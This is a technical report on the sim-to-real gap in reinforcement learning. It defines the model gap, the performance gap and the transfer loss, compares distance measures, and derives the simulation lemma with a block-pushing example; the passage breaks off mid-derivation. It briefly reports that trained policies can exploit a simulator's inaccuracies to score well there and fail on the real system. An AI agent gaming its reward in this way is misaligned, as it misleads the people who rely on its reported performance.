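# The sim-to-real gap in reinforcement learning: measuring model mismatch, and whether meta-learning reduces its cost

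## Simulators, real systems and three different gaps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Trial and error on robots, cars or power grids is slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers usually train the agent in a simulator and then transfer the learned behaviour to the real system. No simulator is exactly right, so behaviour that worked in training often works less well on the real system, or fails outright. Engineers call this problem the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap, but researchers use both names for at least three different quantities.

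### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a robot finger might push a block to the right along a straight track. The *state* $s$ is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the block's position in centimetres. The *action* $a$ is the agent's choice at one step, either to push or to wait. The *transition function* $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state and action. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives the number the agent collects for the step, which here is 1 if the step begins with the block on a mark at 6 cm and 0 otherwise.

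A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies look only at the present state, and perhaps at the clock. A *policy with memory* can use everything that has happened since the start of the episode, an episode being one run of the task. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in it. Since transitions can be random, what one compares is the expected return:

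$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Tasks with no natural end instead use a *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100, roughly takes the place of $H$.

Suppose an engineer has two simulators of the track. The same push moves the block 1 cm in the first simulator, 3 cm in the second and 2 cm on the real track. Each simulator is an *offline model*, meaning a model of the environment that is built before deployment and not changed afterwards, whether it was written by hand from physics or fitted to logged data. Each is also a *base model*, and together they form the *model base*. Neither matches the real track, so this model base, as it stands, does not satisfy realizability, the assumption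 that the real system belongs to the class of models considered.

### Why train on models at all

Researchers train in simulators mostly to save time. Even for video games, which are a cheap and harmless test bed, the standard training run is 200 million frames. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* that a real machine showing 60 frames a second would take more than 38 days to produce that many, not counting the learning computation. Robots can take even longer. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) cite the robot system RT-1, whose makers took 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstration episodes with 13 robots. They contrast this with a simulator that ran thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once and produced a policy for walking on flat ground in under four minutes. The policy then worked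 on the hardware. The tasks are quite different, so the comparison supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the time saved.

Training on a real system can also be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where an agent that does not know how long real circuit breakers take to switch may toggle several in quick succession and cause a short circuit. In a simulator, the agent can repeat that mistake any number of times without damage. A simulator also provides things no real system can, such as exact knowledge of every position and contact, effortless resets, and rare or hazardous situations on demand. However, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *Physical AI* that the simulated consequences of an action can be no more accurate than the simulator's models of contact, materials and motors.

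The real system does not have to be physical, either. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) treats a simulated conversation partner as the offline model and real dialogue as the target.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies and corner cases. This can happen because the learning algorithm searches for whatever earns reward in the simulator. A policy trained in simulation can also fail completely on the real system. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck. When they moved the policy straight to the real arm, it solved the task in none of six trials.

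### Model gap, performance gap, transfer loss

The *model gap* compares the two environments and leaves the policy out of it. One common form takes the worst case over all states and actions:

$$\Delta_P=\max_{s,a}D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),\qquad \Delta_R=\max_{s,a}\big|R_{\text{sim}}(s,a)-R_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big|$$

$D$ stands for some distance between probability distributions. Wagenmaker and colleagues use total variation, which runs from 0 when two distributions are identical to 1 when they never overlap. For the block it is 1, since a push that always moves it 1 cm and a push that always moves it 2 cm have no outcome in common. Aljalbout and colleagues prefer an average over the states and actions that occur on the real system. The average penalises a simulator less when it is wrong only in states and actions that are never visited, but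 it makes the measure depend on behaviour again, because someone has to choose which ones are visited.

The *performance gap* belongs to one policy. It is that policy's return in simulation minus its return on the real system:

$$G(\pi)=J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The *transfer loss* also belongs to one policy, but the simulated return drops out of it altogether:

$$L(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{real}}(\pi')-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

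The transfer loss is the reward the user gives up on the real system by running $\pi$ instead of the best policy there. It can never be negative. It is hard to measure because one would have to know the best achievable real return, which is probably why experimenters tend to report the performance gap and theorists tend to report the transfer loss.

An invented example shows how much the three gaps can differ. The mark is at 6 cm, the block starts at 0, and an episode lasts ten steps. On the real track, three pushes bring the block to the mark, where it earns 1 on each of the seven remaining steps, so the best real return is 7. In the 1 cm simulator, the block needs six pushes and the best return is 4. Two policies achieve this. One checks the block's position and pushes until it reaches the mark, while the other pushes six times without checking and then waits. They are indistinguishable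 in the simulator. On the real track, the first earns 7, but the second pushes the block past the mark, earns only 1, and leaves the block at 12 cm.

In a third case, the simulator is broken and the block is stuck. No policy earns reward, so "never push" is as good as any other, and training may well return it.

The fourth case needs a different task, in which the finger shoves the block against a spring for 100 steps. A firm shove gives a reward of 1 and a gentle one gives 0.95. The simulator matches the real track except that each firm shove on the real track has a 1 percent chance of jamming the block permanently, after which all rewards are 0. Training in the simulator produces a policy that always shoves firmly, which returns 100 in simulation and about 63 in reality. The best policy for the real track returns about 95 there.

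| Policy | Model gap (total variation) | Simulated return | Real return | Performance gap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push until the block is on the mark | 1 | 4 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| Push six times, then wait | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Never push | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Always shove firmly | 0.01 | 100 | 63 | 37 | 32 |

The first two rows have performance gaps of the same size, but one policy is perfect and the other is nearly useless. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as an absolute value, which would also hide the difference in sign. The sign matters in practice. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) studies policies that must keep some quantity, such as damage, below a fixed limit, and finds that a mismatch reduces the safety margin only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning it underestimates that quantity.

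"Never push" also reveals a problem with the objective of sim-to-real transfer as Aljalbout and colleagues write it, which is to minimise the performance gap. Taken literally, a policy that does nothing in either simulation or reality meets that objective perfectly. Presumably they also want a high return in simulation. A small performance gap alone shows that the simulator predicts this policy's return well, not that the return is good.

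### One phrase for all three

Researchers have not settled on which of these gaps the phrase "sim-to-real gap" refers to. Wagenmaker and colleagues use it for the model gap, the mismatch between environments. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "simulation-to-reality gap" more broadly, for any discrepancy between a simulated thing and its real counterpart.

Others use "sim-to-real gap" to mean the performance gap. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), by Da, Turnau and colleagues, defines it as the difference in any one evaluation metric between simulator and reality, for a policy trained in the simulator. Liu, Chen and colleagues apply that definition to agents built on large language models in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026). In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Zhou and colleagues measure the same difference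 and bound its absolute value in a theorem headed "Sim-to-Real Gap". In *PolySim* (2025), Lei, Zhou and colleagues train one humanoid robot policy on several physics engines at once. They define the gap as the largest performance gap over a class of policies, which makes it a property of the simulator.

Theory papers mostly use "sim-to-real gap" for the transfer loss, at least in their formulas. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, introduce the gap on the first page as "the mismatch between simulated and real environments", but three pages later define it as the optimal real value minus the policy's real value. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, make the same switch, but reverse the subtraction because they measure costs. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell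 (2025) also make this switch in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. Readers therefore have to check the formula to know whether a theorem that "bounds the sim-to-real gap" guarantees an accurate simulator, an accurate forecast or a good policy.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Da and colleagues sort the causes of the sim-to-real gap by part of the decision process, which gives four places where simulation and reality can differ.

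- **Observation.** A simulator often hands the agent the complete state, while real sensors deliver part of it, with noise and at a different resolution.
- **Action.** Simulated actions tend to be coarse and to take effect at once. Real motors accept finer commands and respond late.
- **Transition.** The same state and action lead to different next states. Aljalbout and colleagues list many causes, among them bodies that bend where the simulator has them rigid, crude models of contact, wrong friction values, and batteries whose voltage sags under load.
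- **Reward.** Designers write the reward with the simulator in view and miss cases that arise in reality, or they base it on information, such as exact collisions, that the real robot cannot sense.

The scheme also applies fairly well to the language-model agents of Liu and colleagues. For these agents, a transition mismatch is a software tool that times out or returns half its data, though it always responded in training. A reward mismatch is a training score that leaves out delay and fees.

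*Physical AI* instead lists four gaps: dynamics, observation, distribution (training never covered the objects or starting positions that the robot meets) and objective (the simulator counts a success that would not be one in reality, such as a part inserted to the right depth that would not hold in a real fixture). Motors that respond late or weakly fall under dynamics in this list, and there is a good case for putting them there. If $a$ is the command the agent sends, and the state includes commands still on their way, then $P(s'\mid s,a)$ already includes whatever the motor does to the command.

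From here on, this report covers transitions and rewards, and discusses observation only where it limits what an agent can find out about them. Much of the theory lets only the transitions differ between the simulated and real systems. Chen, Wagenmaker, Fickinger and their colleagues all give both systems the same reward function, though Chen and colleagues remark that their result extends easily to rewards that differ too. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) is one paper that treats both transitions and rewards as quantities the simulator has to approximate.

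### Three common responses

*System identification* corrects the model. Engineers record how the real system responds, then adjust the simulator's parameters until the simulator reproduces the recording. In the block example, they would push the block once, measure 2 cm, and set the simulator's push distance to 2 cm.

*Domain randomization* trains one policy to cope with the simulator's error instead of correcting it. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a simulator at random from a family, for instance one with a push distance between 1 and 3 cm, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return over the draws. Chen and colleagues model this as a *latent MDP*, a decision problem in which each episode takes place in one of several environments and the agent isn't told which.

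*Meta-learning* trains an agent on many tasks or models so that it can adapt to a new one with little data. After training on a thousand simulated blocks, for example, the agent might need only one or two pushes to adjust to the real one. The line between meta-learning and domain randomization is blurry, since a randomized policy with memory can also use how far the first push moved the block to choose the next push.

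## Distances between simulated and real transition and reward functions

The model gap $\Delta_P$ contains a distance $D$ between two probability distributions, and researchers use several different distances for $D$. For the 1 cm simulator, whose push falls 1 cm short of the real one, the usual choices give 1, 2, infinity and 1 cm.

### Total variation and L1 distance

For one state and action, the *L1 distance* adds up the differences in probability over all possible next states. *Total variation* (TV) is half of that:

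$$\|P_{\text{sim}}-P_{\text{real}}\|_1=\sum_{s'}\big|P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)-P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)\big|,\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\,\|P_{\text{sim}}-P_{\text{real}}\|_1$$

For a continuous quantity such as position, the sum becomes an integral over probability densities. The block's total variation of 1 corresponds to an L1 distance of 2, and both are the largest values possible.

Total variation also measures how well an observer can tell the simulator from the real track after a single push. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between them, pushes the block once, and shows the result to an observer who knows both models. The observer's best guess is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, which is 100 percent in this example.

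Neither number depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Total variation is 1 whether the simulated push moves the block 1.99 cm or across the room, because without noise it depends only on whether the simulated next state exactly matches the real one.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities over the outcomes of the real system:

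$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,P_{\text{sim}})=\sum_{s'}P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)}$$

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the usual loss for fitting a transition model to data. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable, minimises this divergence on average over the recorded states and actions.

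The divergence is infinite if the real system can produce an outcome that has probability zero in the simulator, such as a 2 cm move in the 1 cm simulator.

The order of the two distributions also matters. The firm shove against the spring jams the block 1 percent of the time in reality and never in the simulator. The divergence for this shove is infinite with the real system first, as in the formula, but $\log(1/0.99)$, about 0.01, with the simulator first. Both orders occur in the literature. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, analyse a bound that puts the simulator first, the order in which a rare real-world jam barely changes the divergence.

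### Wasserstein distance

The *1-Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(P_{\text{sim}},P_{\text{real}})=\inf_{\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Gamma}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance between states, and $\Gamma$ runs over all ways of pairing simulated outcomes with real ones that preserve both distributions. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) compare the distance between the distributions to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand moves and how far. For the block, all the probability moves 1 cm, so the distance is 1 cm.

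Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the Wasserstein distance best matches the intuitive sense of how close a model is to its environment. In their example, the environment randomly adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ from the state, and the model does the same with $c_2$. The KL divergence is infinite unless the two numbers are equal, total variation is 1 if the outcomes don't overlap, and the Wasserstein distance is $|c_1-c_2|$.

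The Wasserstein distance is also easy to bound from above, because the expected distance under any pairing of simulated and real next states is at least as large. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on transferring policies for groups of robots, therefore replaces the Wasserstein distance with the expected distance between simulated and real next states.

A drawback of the Wasserstein distance is that the designer must choose $d$. If the state includes both an angle and a position, the designer must decide how many degrees count as much as a centimetre. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a two-fingered gripper picks up a block. An error in one direction leaves the block between the fingers, while an equal error in the perpendicular direction makes the grasp fail. Euclidean distance treats both errors alike, so the Wasserstein distance does too unless the designer gives the critical direction more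 weight.

The jammed block is a worse case. If $d$ depends only on position, it is zero between a jammed block and a free one in the same place, even though the jam cuts the return from 100 to about 63. The Wasserstein distance also averages over outcomes, so a 1 percent chance of a 100 cm error counts the same as a constant error of 1 cm.

### The same error with noise

Real pushes vary. Suppose the block's movement has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the same in the simulator and on the track, and the average movement is still off by $\delta=1$ cm. Then

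$$\mathrm{TV}=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)-1,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad W_1=\delta,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Noise $\sigma$ | L1 distance | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | infinite | 1 cm |
| 0.1 cm | almost 2 | almost 1 | 50 | 1 cm |
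| 1 cm | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 cm |
| 10 cm | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 1 cm |

The simulator's error is 1 cm in every row. Total variation and the divergence measure how easily an observer could tell the two models apart from an outcome, and noise makes that harder. With 1 cm of noise, the observer in the guessing game is right only 69 percent of the time. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outcomes have shifted, which the noise doesn't change.

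The 1 cm error in the last row still matters over many pushes, because a constant error adds up in full while noise partly cancels. After 100 pushes with 10 cm of noise each, the simulated block is on average 100 cm behind the real one, and the noise in its position has grown to 100 cm. The total variation between the two final positions is 0.38, up from 0.04 for a single push.

Engineers often report the mean squared error of the predicted next state instead of any of these distances. *G-Sim* (2025), which builds simulators with the help of language models, warns that this score only rewards a simulator for predicting the average outcome. For example, if a real push moves the block 2 cm on average, with 1 cm of noise, a simulator that always moves it exactly 2 cm has the lowest possible mean squared error. But its total variation distance from the real distribution of outcomes is 1, its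 divergence is infinite, and its Wasserstein distance is about 0.8 cm.

### The ratio of transition probabilities

The ratio $\zeta(s'\mid s,a)=P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)/P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)$ has a value for each outcome $s'$, whereas the distances above are single numbers. It is above 1 for outcomes more common in reality and below 1 for those more common in simulation. Averaging its logarithm over real outcomes gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

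*Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell, 2021) uses the ratio to predict a policy's real return from simulated runs. It multiplies each simulated reward by the ratios of all the transitions that led up to it, so runs that are more likely in reality than in the simulator count for more. This works only if everything that can happen in reality can also happen in the simulator. In the noiseless 1 cm simulator, the ratio is 0 for the simulated move and involves a division by zero for the real one, so reweighting those runs cannot recover the real return.

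With 1 cm of noise, the ratio for a push that moves the block $x$ cm is $e^{x-1.5}$, or about 0.6 for a 1 cm move and 1.6 for a 2 cm move. These ratios multiply over a run, so ten 2 cm pushes get a weight of about 148 and ten 1 cm pushes get less than 0.01. A few unusual runs can therefore dominate the estimate. Katdare and colleagues prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the horizon, and in practice they limit the horizon to about 100 steps.

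### Worst case or visited states

All of these measures apply to one state and one action. A score for the whole simulator can take the maximum over all state-action pairs, as $\Delta_P$ does, or the average over the pairs that a policy $\pi$ visits:

$$\Delta_{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

The two scores can rank simulators in opposite orders. Consider two new simulators of the noiseless track, each with the correct 2 cm push and one fault. In the *short-track* simulator, the block does not move when the finger pushes it from 8 cm or beyond. In the *sticky* simulator, every push has a 10 percent chance of leaving the block where it is. Measured by total variation, with the averages taken over the ten steps of an episode on the real track, the scores are:

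| Simulator | Worst case | "Push until the block is on the mark" | "Push six times, then wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-track | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sticky | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The sticky simulator's worst-case distance from the real system is one tenth of the short-track simulator's. But a policy that stops at 6 cm never reaches the fault in the short-track simulator, so that simulator is perfect for that policy. For the policy that pushes six times, the sticky simulator is again the better one.

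Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, distinguish global from local misspecification. They object that the global version requires a model to be accurate even at state-action pairs that only bad policies visit. In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Dong, Keramati and Brunskill (2021) construct a case where no available model is accurate everywhere, and prove that choosing a model first and then a policy is suboptimal in that case. Their algorithm scores model-policy pairs.

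The distance also depends on which states it is averaged over. Aljalbout and colleagues use the states visited in the real system, while Xu and colleagues use those visited in the simulator. Sampling simulated visits requires no real-world trials, but it can miss states that the real system reaches. In the 1 cm simulator, six pushes move the block to 6 cm, so a simulated average would leave out the stretch from 6 to 12 cm where the real block ends up.

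A more basic weakness of the average is that it applies to only one policy. Further training changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, and tends to lead the agent to states where the simulator's rewards are too high. The worst case applies to every policy, but a single small region of the state space with a large mismatch can determine its value. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an intermediate approach. It sorts transitions into clusters, estimates a Kullback-Leibler divergence for each cluster, and uses the estimates to decide which simulated transitions to keep.

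### Errors that change the predicted value

Some errors make no difference to the task at all. A simulator might get the colour of the block wrong, for example. *Value-aware* distances leave such errors out by comparing next states only through a *value function* $V(s)$, the return that a policy can expect from state $s$ onwards:

$$\Delta_V(s,a)=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]\,\Big|$$

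Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the value depends on only some state dimensions, even a large error in the others does not affect the policy. Maximum likelihood cannot account for this.

In the block example, one simulator can have a smaller error in centimetres than another but a larger error in value. Let $V$ be the value, on the real track, of the policy that pushes until the block is on the mark. A real first push moves the block to 2 cm, which is worth 7 over the remaining nine steps. The 1 cm simulator puts it at 1 cm. From there, real pushes take it to 3, 5 and 7 cm, past the mark, so that position is worth 0 and the value error is 7. A simulator whose push moves the block 4 cm puts it at 4 cm, which is worth 8, so its value error is only 1 although its error in centimetres is twice as large.

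This policy is perfect on the real track, so transfer can succeed even with a value error of 7. The signed value errors at the policy's six simulated pushes are −7, +6, −6, +5, −5 and +4, and their sum, −3, is its performance gap.

Xu and colleagues trained an agent in one grid world, where it moves between squares, to reach a goal in another with a different layout. The existing method DARC adds the logarithm of the ratio $\zeta$ to the simulated reward, which penalises transitions that are unlikely in the target layout. The route to the goal went through a few squares where the layouts differed, so the penalty kept the agent stuck in a room. Xu and colleagues' method keeps simulated transitions when the values agree. It reached the goal, since the squares on either side of the difference had nearly the same value. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) discards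 no simulated transitions. It uses the correlation between simulated and real samples and corrects the simulator's bias when it evaluates the policy.

Value-aware distances are closely linked to the older ones. The L1 distance is the largest $\Delta_V$ over all functions with values between −1 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance is the largest over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that minimising the value-aware loss is the same as minimising the Wasserstein distance.

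Zhu and colleagues add two conditions. The loss must be the worst case over all functions whose steepness stays within a given limit, and the true value function must also stay within that limit, which bounded rewards alone do not ensure. On the track, at whole-centimetre positions, the value changes by up to 9 per centimetre, so Wasserstein distances of 1 and 2 cm allow value errors of up to 9 and 18. The actual errors are 7 and 1. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) states more generally that comparing models through one particular function gives tighter bounds, while the Wasserstein distance is easier to interpret.

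The main objection to value-aware distances is that they depend on the choice of $V$, so the error can change even when the track and the simulator do not. For the policy that pushes six times, the first-push error of the 4 cm simulator falls from 1 to 0, because the real block and the simulated one would each land on the mark exactly once. If the mark moves to 2 cm and the policy is again to push until the block is on it, the error rises to 9.

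Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if both models give the same one-step value predictions for every policy and function in those sets. As the sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. They therefore argue for keeping the sets small, so that a model with limited capacity can be accurate about what it will be used for. A simulator that must serve policies nobody has trained yet can't rely on a small set of policies, so it probably has to match the true model more closely.

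In practice, the right $V$ is unknown while the model is still being fitted, so algorithms use their current estimate. Voelcker and colleagues found in their 2022 paper that this could fail badly with neural networks. An estimated $V$ is unreliable at states outside the training data, and a model can score well by predicting a far-off state that happens to have the right value. In their pendulum task, the value-aware loss did best of the three losses they compared when the value function was linear, but diverged when it was a neural network.

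Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a different fault, which affects models with random outcomes. When an algorithm estimates the loss from single samples, the loss gains an extra term, the variance of $V$ under the model. Minimising this loss favours models with too little randomness, even if the data cover everything. Subtracting an estimate of the variance corrects this for model fitting.

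### Reward mismatch

The reward gap $\Delta_R$ looks simpler, because it compares two numbers rather than two distributions. If the simulator's designer puts the mark at 5 cm instead of 6 cm, the rewards differ by 1 at both positions, so $\Delta_R=1$.

The absolute difference between two reward functions, though, is a poor measure of whether they favour the same policies. If the simulator gives a reward of 10 on the mark instead of 1, the gap is 9 but the best policies are the same. Now suppose that, in the spring task without jamming, the simulator gives 0.94 for a firm shove where the real system gives 1. The gap is only 0.06, but the gentle shove, at 0.95, now looks better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about squared differences: rewards that are far apart can rank all policies alike, while rewards that are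 close together can rank them in opposite orders. Such a reversal matters less when the rewards are close in absolute terms; here, choosing the gentle shove loses 0.05 of reward per step.

EPIC and STARC compare reward functions by the behaviour they favour. EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first removes *potential shaping*, a bonus for moving towards certain states that cancels out over an episode and so does not change which policy is best. It then computes a distance from the correlation between the two rewards, so their scale does not matter. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of measures that give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward. Two rewards therefore rank policies similarly if and only if their STARC distance is small. These rankings assume a single transition function, but in sim-to-real transfer the transitions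 usually differ too.

That creates a second way for rewards to disagree. The reward function may be correct and still receive the wrong states. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates the two effects. Written for single states, its decomposition is

$$R_{\text{real}}(s_{\text{real}})-R_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})=\underbrace{R_{\text{real}}(s_{\text{real}})-R_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{real}})}_{\text{response error}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{real}})-R_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{state-displacement error}}$$

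After three pushes, the real block is on the mark at 6 cm and earns a reward of 1. In the simulator that moves the block 1 cm per push, it is at 3 cm and earns 0. The simulator's reward function is correct, so the response error is 0 and the whole difference in reward comes from state displacement.

Suppose the designer also puts the simulated mark at 3 cm by mistake. The simulated reward is then 1, the same as the real reward, because the response error of 1 and the state-displacement error of −1 cancel. A policy that pushes three times and waits would have a return of 7 in both simulation and reality, so the performance gap would be zero even though the simulator's transitions and rewards are both wrong.

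Da and colleagues attribute reward mismatch to faulty reward design and to the indirect effects of delayed or coarse actions. Those indirect effects are mostly state displacement, so a score that includes them under both rewards and transitions counts them twice. Xu, Katdare and *IDEA* all avoid this problem by assuming that the simulator and the real system share one reward function. An engineer who doubts that assumption can run the simulator's reward function on states recorded from the real system and compare the results with the real rewards. Because the states are the same, any disagreement is response error.

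## How an error in the model becomes a loss of reward

The *simulation lemma* uses a distance between two environments to bound how much a policy's return can differ between them. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in a 2002 paper on exploration, and Wagenmaker and colleagues call it perhaps the first theoretical result on transfer in reinforcement learning. The derivation here follows Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

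### From one step to a whole episode

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every state and action, the L1 distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions is at most $\varepsilon$, and the simulated and real rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Fix one policy. Let $V_h(s)$ be the reward it can expect on the real system from step $h$ to the end, starting in state $s$, and let $\hat V_h(s)$ be the same quantity in the simulator. Write $P$ and $\hat P$ for the next-state distributions under the policy, and $R$ and $\hat R$ for its expected rewards. Then

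$$\hat V_h(s)-V_h(s)=\underbrace{\hat R(s)-R(s)}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s)-P(s'\mid s)\big)V_{h+1}(s')}_{\text{transition error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\big(\hat V_{h+1}(s')-V_{h+1}(s')\big)}_{\text{later errors}}$$

The reward error is at most $\varepsilon_R$. The error from later steps is an average of the differences at the next step, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

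The transition error is at most $\varepsilon(H-h)/2$. After step $h$ there are $H-h$ steps left, so $V_{h+1}$ lies between 0 and $H-h$. Subtracting the midpoint $(H-h)/2$ from every value doesn't change the error, because both distributions add up to 1 and the constant cancels. The shifted values are at most $(H-h)/2$ in size, which gives the bound. In other words, the simulator puts at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states, and a wrong next state can lose at most all the remaining reward.

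Adding up $\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon(H-h)/2$ over the steps from 1 to $H$ gives the lemma:

$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|\le H\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

The loss from reward errors grows with the horizon $H$, while the loss from transition errors grows roughly with $H^2$, because a wrong next state can affect the reward at every later step and a wrong reward affects only its own step.

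### From the performance gap to the transfer loss

The lemma limits the performance gap, which compares one policy in two environments. The transfer loss compares two policies in one environment. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy on the real system and $\hat\pi$ the best in the simulator. Adding and subtracting their simulated returns gives

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)=\big[J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\big]$$

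The middle bracket is zero or negative, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the simulator. The lemma covers the other two, so the transfer loss is at most twice the lemma's bound:

$$L(\hat\pi)\le 2H\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

If training stops at a policy whose simulated return is $\eta$ below the best, the bound grows by $\eta$. Wagenmaker and colleagues state the result as $2H^2$ times the total variation, slightly more than double the transition part of this bound.

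The factor of two is sometimes necessary. Suppose a firm shove has a true reward of 0.6 and a gentle one 0.4, but the simulator gives both 0.5, so $\varepsilon_R$ is 0.1. Because the two are tied in the simulator, training may return the policy that always shoves gently, which loses 0.2 per step, twice $\varepsilon_R$.

For discounted tasks, the same argument gives

$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

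and again twice that for the transfer loss. With $\gamma=0.99$, each unit of $\varepsilon$ adds 4,950 to the bound on the performance gap, although no return can exceed 100.

### How tight the bound is

Suppose that at each step the real system has a 0.5 percent chance of falling into a state that pays nothing and that it never leaves. Until then every step pays 1. The simulator omits this fault, so it puts 0.5 percent too much probability on carrying on and 0.5 percent too little on falling, which makes $\varepsilon=0.01$. Over 100 steps, the simulated return is 100 and the real return is

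$$\sum_{t=0}^{99}0.995^t=\frac{1-0.995^{100}}{0.005}\approx 78.8$$

The omitted fault costs about 21.2, and the lemma's bound is $0.01\times100\times99/4=24.75$. For a worst-case bound, that is close.

The bound overshoots because it adds a fresh error of $\varepsilon/2$ at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr instead follow the *overlap*, the amount of probability that the simulated and real state distributions have in common. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. Inside the overlap the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and outside it by at most 1. Summing over the episode gives

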